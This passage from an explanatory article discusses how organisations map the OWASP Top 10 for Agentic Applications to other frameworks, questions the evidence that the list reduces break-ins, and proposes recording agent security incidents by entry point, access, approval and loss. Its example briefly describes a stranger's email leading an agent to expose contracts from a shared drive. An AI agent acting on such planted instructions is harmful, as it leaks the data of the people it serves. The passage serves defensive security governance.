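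Some organisations have begun to connect the lists. OWASP synchronised its longer guide with the Top 10 in December 2025, and Sotiropoulos plans further mappings, including one to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* reports that Microsoft mapped the Top 10 to Copilot Studio on 30 March. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of an AI governance framework for the financial industry, links to six of the ten entries, leaving out tool misuse, identity abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. A bank that relied on these links alone would miss the entry that best fits an over-privileged payment agent.

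Most of the other evidence of use comes from OWASP. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to OWASP's threats or use them in products, and that the internet company GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into operation. The GoDaddy example shows that OWASP's work has influence, but it doesn't involve the threat list. The references show that companies find the threats convenient to cite, but not that using the list reduces break-ins. Testing that would require pooling incident records from companies with and without the list, which the competing lists make difficult.

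Organisations can collect those records without first choosing one list. For each incident, they could note separately how any attacker got in, what access the agent used, who approved the action and what the company lost. For the stolen contracts, they would record a stranger's email, access to the shared drive, no approval and a lost folder. An analyst could later file that record under any of the schemes, but could not easily move one labelled only "rogue action" or "privilege risk" to another scheme.
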